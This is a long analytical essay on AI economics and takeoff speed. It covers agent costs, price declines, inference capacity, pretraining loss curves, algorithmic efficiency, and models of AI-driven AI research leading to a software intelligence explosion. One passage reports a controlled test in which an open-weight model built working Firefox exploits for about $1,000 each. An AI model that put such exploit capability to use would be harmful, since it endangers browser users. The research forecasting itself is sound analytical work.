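A human software engineer on this chart costs $120 an hour. Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 an hour where its performance starts to level off. OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 an hour at its full horizon, which is tasks of an hour and a half that it fails half the time. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore costs roughly $240, about 25 times as much as a 45-minute task at roughly $10, though it is less than three times as long.

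Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. But the chart covers few models, and METR based its prices for o3 and GPT-5 on those of o1. Ord suspects these estimates are several times too high.

A bigger problem with the method is that the dollar figure on the chart is a limit for each task, and most tasks use much less. According to the LessWrong post that compared AI costs with human wages, raising the limit lengthens a model's horizon partly by letting it finish a few very long tasks. Ord's method then divides the budget for those long tasks by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while the chart implies a budget of more than $10. Across several models, the method overstated the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. According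 to both analyses, the cost per task has risen, but it is much less clear that it has risen faster than the length of the tasks.

### The best capability and a fixed capability

The price of a given capability can fall steeply even as the cost of running the best agents rises. Suppose the best agent of one year does a two-hour job for $20. A year later, the best agent does a sixteen-hour job for $160, and a small new model does the two-hour job for $2. The cost of the best agent's job has risen eightfold, its cost per hour of work hasn't changed, and the two-hour job costs a tenth of what it did. The cost lag depends on how fast the cost of the same job falls.

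Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That pace is equivalent to about fivefold a year (3^(12/8)), at the bottom of the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI estimated at the time.

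*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), also for Epoch AI, gives a more systematic estimate. On five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079 of the original cost is left after a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time. In January 2025, a model in the o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. That drop is far steeper than the average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths and 7- to 10-fold a year on games.

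Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that the figures are not exact. Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to technology. A developer may charge a premium for an ability that only it offers, then lose that premium once competitors arrive. One reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the low price may be a subsidy.

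Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much slower fall from a different calculation. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices with capability scores estimated from many benchmarks, and fitted

log p = α + βθ + δ

Here p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, β is the extra that buyers pay for capability, α is a constant, and δ is the price level in a given month for a model of fixed capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year, which means the price of a fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold.

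Part of the difference arises because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Roodman follows the cheapest one that is good enough. Probably more of it arises because Zhu's main index is per token. On FrontierMath, the price per token rose while the cost of reaching the score fell, and a per-token index records only the price increase and any gain in capability that came with it. Zhu also tried an index per completed task and could not establish any decline. But its token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Zhu accepts that these counts cannot test Epoch AI's result.

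Roodman's figure is therefore more relevant to the cost lag, but Zhu's results show that the decline was uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, as cheap new models were released, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. A buyer waiting for a price might see no change for half a year and then a large drop.

### Where the savings come from

The cost of a task is roughly

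tokens written × compute per token × price of compute

so savings on each part multiply. Suppose that in one year developers make a model half the size, cut its answers to a third of their length, get 1.5 times as many tokens out of each chip with better software, and buy chips that do 1.5 times as much for the money. Together these made-up savings cut the cost by 2 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5-fold, although no single one is more than threefold.

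Smaller models do less arithmetic per token, and developers can use distillation to make them nearly as capable as large ones. Developers can also reduce the number of reasoning tokens by training a model to stop exploring once it has the answer, or by building a stronger model that needs fewer intermediate steps, as may have happened on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI lists several ways that serving software saves compute. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one at a time. With sparse attention, the model uses only part of the earlier text for each new token. Other methods compress the stored record of that text or pack it more tightly into memory, so one chip can serve more users.

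Better chips also lower the cost, but they cannot explain most of the fall. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about six times as fast as the price of compute.

### Calculating the cost lag

For a price that falls by a factor f every year, the cost lag T, in years, is

T = ln(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ ln(f)

The job in Epoch AI's example costs $50,000 at first, so its price has to fall 100-fold to reach the $500 a buyer would pay. If the price falls 5-fold a year, the lag is ln(100) ÷ ln(5), or 4.61 ÷ 1.61, which is 2.9 years. At 10-fold a year it is 2.0 years, and at 13-fold 1.8 years. Going from 10-fold to 13-fold shortens the lag by only about ten weeks, so a more precise average would not change the answer much.

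The formula assumes a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as time passes after that score is first reached. The rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines evenly on a logarithmic scale over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold, a 100-fold fall takes about 1.4 years instead of 1.8, and a 10,000-fold fall takes about 4.2 years instead of 3.6. A capability that is moderately too expensive at first therefore becomes affordable sooner than the constant rate implies, while an extremely expensive one takes longer.

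### If the cheap model is worse than its scores

These calculations assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. Epoch AI's warning about distilled models is a reason to doubt that assumption. How much this matters depends on whether the gap between scores and usefulness is constant or growing.

Suppose a buyer always pays three times the benchmark price for a model that really is as good. The benchmark price must then fall 300-fold before the buyer can do the job for $500. If prices fall 10-fold a year, this adds almost six months. If the gap instead keeps growing, so that the real price falls only half as much as the benchmark price on a logarithmic scale, the lag doubles.

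| Years until the $50,000 job costs $500 | 5-fold a year | 10-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model is as good as its scores | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Equally useful model costs 3 times as much | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Equally useful model costs 10 times as much | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Only half of the measured fall is real | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

There is some evidence for a modest fixed gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared models on 17 benchmarks. It found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the extra four months correspond to a factor of about 2.4 in price. This is only a rough guide, because open-weight models are not always small or distilled.

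Zhu's check for contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data, suggests a result closer to the bottom row. Six benchmarks showed signs of contamination. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly decline in log price from 0.89 to 0.38. If the decline in cost per task slowed by the same proportion, the lag would more than double. Nobody has shown that it does, and Epoch AI's five benchmarks are a different set.

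Some of the cost of real work isn't compute. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary noted that businesses also pay for retries, checking, and a person to approve the result. If that person costs $200 a job and the cost of compute falls 10-fold a year, the total for the $50,000 job reaches $500 after 2.2 years, when the compute costs $300. The total can't fall below $200 until someone finds a cheaper way to check the work.

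### How many agents the chips can run

The supply of chips limits how widely even a cheap capability can be used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity measured by arithmetic alone grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that also counts memory and communication between chips. Both matter for agents. Memory matters because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates text, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating.

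Newer chips both add to the world's computing capacity and make each task cheaper, so multiplying the growth in capacity by the whole fall in cost (4.6 × 13, or about 60) would count them twice. If chips accounted for a factor of 2 in the 13-fold fall, the other improvements would account for 6.5, and the number of tasks the world can do would grow by 4.6 × 6.5, or about 30-fold, each year. At that rate, a company able to run only 10,000 copies of a model could run a million after about sixteen months, provided that its own capacity grew as fast as the world's.

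The 4.6-fold pace may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continues, total computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate, and a faster pace will have to come from chips better suited to running agents.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. It estimates that two years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones, although slow construction of data centres could delay this.

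Demand may absorb all of the efficiency gains. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, a developer that halves its costs has little reason to halve its prices, so the cost lag gets longer for customers but not for the developer, which pays the lower cost whatever it charges.

### Why open-weight models catch up sooner

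*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a much shorter delay. It counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags are fairly typical, as DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

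A three-month lag is compatible with a cost lag of two years because the two measure different things. Moonshot had to match a proprietary model's ability, but not at a hundredth of the price. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall by a factor of only 1.9 in 93 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's price per token as half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they know the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers.

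The open-weight lag is also measured from a later starting point. Raschka counts from a model's public release, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a developer first gets an ability to work in January at $50,000 a task, and releases it a year later, when the price has fallen to $5,000. An open-weight model matches it three months after that, at about $2,800, so the open-weight lag is three months. The price doesn't reach $500 until the end of the second year, which makes the cost lag two years.

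For nine months in this example, anyone can download a model with the capability, but few can afford to use it widely. The expense gives some protection against mass automation, but much less against misuse. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users.

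## Whether pretraining has stalled and how much progress needs more compute

Falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, but the slow-takeoff argument assumes that developers must pay for longer thinking to get new ones, because more pretraining no longer helps much. When Ord first made that assumption in February 2025, outsiders could judge it only from press reports and the released models. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining losses in late 2026.

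### GPT-4.5 and the apparent plateau

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the reports of a stall. OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, and called it its largest model yet. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers in July. o1, which OpenAI had made by adding RL to GPT-4o's base, cost less per token than GPT-4.5 and did better on tests of reasoning.

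A company might withdraw a very large model because the pretraining run was not worth the money, or because the model costs too much to serve even though pretraining went well. It was fair to conclude that the biggest runs were no longer worth the money, but prices and benchmark scores could not rule out the second explanation. Pretraining loss can distinguish the two because it measures the pretrained model before any RL.

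### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. To show how that learning had progressed, OpenAI released the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training.

Long chains of thought do not lower pretraining loss, which is also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then averages these values. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

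These are some of OpenAI's results, with the first two from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
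| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for years, apart from GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes the small gap in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Raschka maintains that pretraining never plateaued and was just too boring to get attention. GPT-4.5 partly supports him, because the larger training run lowered the loss. But OpenAI soon withdrew it and went back to models with higher losses, so Ord described the company's products correctly, although the plateau later ended.

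METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

loss = L − 0.022 × (t − T) before the break

loss = L − 0.156 × (t − T) after it

Here t is the date in years, T is the date of the break, and L is the loss at that date. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take more than five years at the old rate, but takes about nine months at the new one.

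The factor of seven is fairly uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Much of the fall before 2026 came in a single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the old slope depends heavily on one model. The new slope covers less than a year. Still, the unreleased November model did not create the break, because Cotra and Denain left it out of the fit, and its loss is even lower.

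Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. From a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the new rate, or in about 18 to 30 months at the old one.

### What could explain the break

OpenAI may have found better methods, used more compute, or finally applied discoveries it already had. gw's account of a two-year backlog combines all three, and he or she criticises METR for leaving it out. The dates are consistent with that account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three or four months.

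If gw is right, the stall was an engineering failure at one company and says little about the limits of pretraining.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of the measurement. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a newer tokenizer splits a text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If it doesn't, the change could have hidden some real progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

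Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which newer models see more of in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three sets were strongly correlated, and the choice of set barely changed his main result. That makes the objection less worrying, although OpenAI's sample is small and private, so nobody outside the company can repeat its test.

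Ivanov's main result helps to show how much pretraining still contributes. He fitted this equation to models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of their progress came without any fall in loss, and the rest came with lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure the split holds for the leading closed models, but at least among open-weight models, pretraining was still part of the progress in the years when it had supposedly stalled.

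The most useful extra data would be the training compute behind each point, because plotting loss against date can't show why it fell. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A steep fall in loss at constant compute would mean better algorithms or data, while a fall that tracked compute would mean that OpenAI got the improvement by using more compute.

### Anthropic's curve

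Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, and 机器之心 lists them:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

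Anthropic's much lower numbers do not mean its models are better predictors, because the companies tested on different text. The same model might score 0.9 on one company's code and 0.3 on a set full of repeated phrases. Percentage falls are also hard to compare, because every text has some unpredictability that sets a minimum score for any model, and nobody knows how close either company is to that minimum. We can compare the shape of each curve, meaning when it bends and how its slope changes.

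Loss stayed the same across the three Sonnet models for eight months, while reports of a pretraining stall were circulating. Over the longer run, Anthropic's loss fell more steadily than OpenAI's. It fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

That doubling comes partly from mixing private and public dates. In August, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with a loss of 0.248, when it already had an internal model at 0.238. If Anthropic took one to three months to release the November model, the rate since Mythos Preview would be 0.030 to 0.038 a year, or one and a half to nearly two times the old rate. METR also finds a less clear acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years before 2026 while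 OpenAI's was relatively flat. We would expect this from gw's explanation, since a company that keeps improving its pretraining has less of a backlog to release.

### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

On the same day, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of compute, many of them considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years.

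At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 used a fifth of 10^26. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from there, a leading model three years later would have used

2 × 10^25 × 4³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL and other later training as well as pretraining. This matters for Ord's argument because it means Anthropic fitted both pretraining and large-scale RL into runs at most five times the size of GPT-4's.

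Any exceptions may be the important ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Nesov has no inside information and had to revise an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series. The new guess is about a quarter of that because it assumes half as many chips, each running at half the speed to do more precise arithmetic.

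If Nesov is right about the exceptions, more compute was still part of the best models' progress. dprkay, wondering why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, had already suggested that Mythos was on the usual trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but this is consistent with compute growing at its old rate and still adding to progress while something else caused the speed-up.

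A FLOP count for the final run also omits much of the compute used to develop a model. Anthropic needs compute to test ideas and to make artificial training data, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos. A model made this way can need little compute in its final run only because the developer already used a lot to train the model it was distilled from.

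Setting those costs aside, Kaplan thinks a developer that didn't limit its own research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. Other companies might find this harder. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it doesn't have their data.

### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the training compute needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth. In early 2025, Ord used an estimate of threefold.

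To get such a figure, researchers put many models on one scale of ability and then separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. A simple version of the equation is

ability = k × log₁₀(compute) + g × year + constant

The coefficient k is the number of points a model gains from ten times the compute, and g is the number of points gained each year by models with the same compute. To keep ability fixed, log₁₀(compute) must fall by g ÷ k a year, so compute efficiency improves by a factor of 10^(g ÷ k) a year. With made-up values of k = 9 and g = 7, that factor is 10^0.78, or about 6. A modest error in k changes the result a lot, since with k = 12 and the same g the factor would be about 3.8.

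If the compute needed for a fixed result falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold in two years. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 2.8 × 10^24. If the first run cost $100 million, the later one would cost $2.8 million at the same price of compute, or $11 million if the compute needed fell threefold a year.

The difference also changes how long a tenfold step in effective compute takes. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency:

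| Growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2-fold a year | 15 months | 11 months |
| None | 25 months | 15 months |

With the higher estimate, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would still gain a tenfold step every fifteen months. The same step would take twenty months if compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms didn't improve.

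The same estimate allows a rough check of Kaplan's claim. Over three years, sixfold annual gains compound to a factor of 216, while going from GPT-4's compute to 10^26 adds a factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total. If a model such as Fable used 3 × 10^26, they still account for two thirds. Both results support Kaplan's description if the sixfold figure is right.

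The sixfold figure may be too low, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of closed models, and McCandlish says they usually guess too high for Anthropic's. If their estimates were right for models from three years ago but are now four times too high, correcting the error would multiply the annual rate by about 1.6, raising it from sixfold to nine- or tenfold.

An estimate based on benchmark scores could also overstate progress in training. Scores rise when a model thinks for longer, so the estimate counts longer thinking as better training unless it holds answer length fixed. The developer saves training compute, but the model uses more compute each time someone runs it, which offsets part of the saving. Loss curves avoid this problem, but they don't capture the gains from RL.

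Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a new design that saves about 10% of the compute in a 10^20 FLOP run but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Testing old and new methods only in large runs would give a much higher estimate of the gain than testing them in small ones. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, when their runs haven't grown much, which keeps the distortion small. Even so, researchers found the methods behind the sixfold figure while compute was growing, so progress might be slower than the bottom row of the table implies if training runs stopped getting bigger.

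### The part of the slow-takeoff argument that remains

The claim that pretraining has stalled no longer holds. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen quickly since early 2026, Anthropic's has kept falling, and the disclosures suggest that a developer can make much of this progress without enormous training runs. Despite poor returns on RL, developers can therefore still improve models through pretraining, not only by having them think longer.

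A lower loss may reduce the need for long reasoning, which would make a model cheaper to use. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. But if a developer lowers the loss by making the model larger, every token costs more, as happened with GPT-4.5.

Better algorithms also lower the cost of using a model less than the cost of training it, because a model's size grows only with the square root of its training compute. If a result needs 36 times less training compute after two years, the model can be about six times smaller, and each token costs about a sixth as much. A task that requires 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer would still cost about 17 times what that answer did before. Shorter reasoning, better serving software or cheaper chips would have to offset the remaining increase.

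## Whether the compute cost of experiments limits AI-driven AI research

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can look for ways to make AI software more efficient, then use the more efficient software to find further improvements faster. Whether progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how much compute it takes to test them.

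### The feedback loop

In many models of a software intelligence explosion, including Forethought's, the outcome depends on a single number, r. Davidson gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

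To see why, suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of the total effort takes twice as much new work as the doubling before it, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r. If the workforce stays constant within each round, then

time for the next round = time for this round × 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes a year, the next two go like this:

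| Round | r = 1.5: length | r = 1.5: efficiency since the start | r = 0.5: length | r = 0.5: efficiency since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2.8 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 8 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 23 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |

With r at 1.5, all the later rounds together would take less than fifteen months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency, though real software would hit some limit first. With r at 0.5, AI would keep improving its own software, but more and more slowly.

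Reasoning that takes more compute delays this process but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If each AI researcher needs ten times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a tenth as many researchers, and the first round takes ten years instead of one. But r doesn't change, so the rounds still get shorter if r is above 1. Token use could prevent an explosion if it rose with every new generation, because the workforce would then grow more slowly than software efficiency.

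### Ideas and the chips to test them

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, but labour is the only input to research in the simple model. A million AI researchers with only enough chips for a hundred experiments would spend most of their time waiting.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that includes both inputs:

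software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times faster. Ten times as much of both makes it ten times faster.

This formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. A more general version lets it vary:

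progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and K is compute, both relative to today's level, and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the equation turns into Greenblatt's. With compute fixed, the speed-up from extra labour is:

| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
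| 100 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 14 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 54 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could little more than double the pace of AI research. At 0.83, they could make it up to 54 times faster, which would be enough for a fast takeoff. With ten times today's labour, however, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give almost the same speed-up, so it is hard to tell which is right using evidence from today's companies.

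Fixed compute raises the r needed for an explosion, even with an elasticity of 1. Research input then grows only 0.55 times as fast as labour on a logarithmic scale, so r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. With a lower elasticity, growth eventually slows whatever the value of r.

Davidson points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This can bring the threshold back to 1, because the compute term in the formula then grows along with labour. But it works only if researchers can learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. To learn how a method behaves in a 10^26 FLOP run, they may need a run of close to that size, however good their other algorithms are.

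AI researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, research goes fastest when a developer uses 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% to run experiments. If reasoning takes ten times as much compute, research slows 3.5-fold, rather than tenfold as in the simple model, because experiments keep their share of the chips.

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's recent speed-up, about 80% of which METR tentatively credits to AI assistance. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share to less than half, and says the result doesn't depend on Greenblatt's exact formula. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so figures for the company's R&D compute over the past year would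 support the calculation better.

### Improvements that pay only in large runs

AI researchers limited to small experiments can easily miss scale-dependent algorithms, which save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. In an example from Davidson's November 2026 essay, a design that makes the largest runs four times as efficient shows a gain of only 10% in small experiments, so the researchers might not pursue it.

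Scale dependence also inflates estimates of r. If a company makes its runs 1,000 times larger after discovering a method, the whole saving at the larger scale counts as algorithmic progress, although much of it depends on the added compute. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would barely grow, so new methods would bring only the smaller gain they give at existing scale.

Davidson describes a measurement that would correct for this. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. To match the 2026 model, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. The company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected efficiency gain is 2.5 times.

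The corrected gain is about 24% smaller on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for r. An r of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, still enough for an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. So if r is close to 1, even a modest correction could determine whether an explosion happens.

Davidson still thinks scale dependence is probably not a significant drag, because he guesses that companies compare their methods about once a quarter. If compute grows threefold a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in a quarter, so companies measure each method at close to the scale at which they found it. The method helps more as runs get bigger, but by then both the old and new recipes include it, so the extra benefit cancels out.

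That is a guess about private measurements, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to check it. Outsiders who compare public models released years apart would need a larger correction. Even if his reply is right, an AI researcher without a large cluster would still struggle to discover methods that work only in large runs.

### How well AI chooses experiments

An AI researcher that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, including choosing pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts. On each problem, the person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison.

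Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and assigned at least two to each problem. They paid them to read up on the subject beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for the models.

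The main measure is how much chip time the expert and the model each need to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours of chip time and the model matches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

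The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that, so they are reaching an expert's result much sooner. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so their lead over the expert's result is not growing as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used the chip 1.38 times as efficiently as at its ordinary maximum effort, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency.

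Spending about $100 more on reasoning would not be worthwhile on TasteVal, where 40 hours on the chip cost only $100. But if the same percentage saving held for a $1 million experiment, that extra reasoning would save about $275,000. The cost of reasoning is therefore the smallest obstacle for the most expensive experiments.

TasteVal leaves out much of what makes frontier research expensive. Its experiments fit on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. It also supplies the problem, while human researchers have to decide which problems are worth working on. Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

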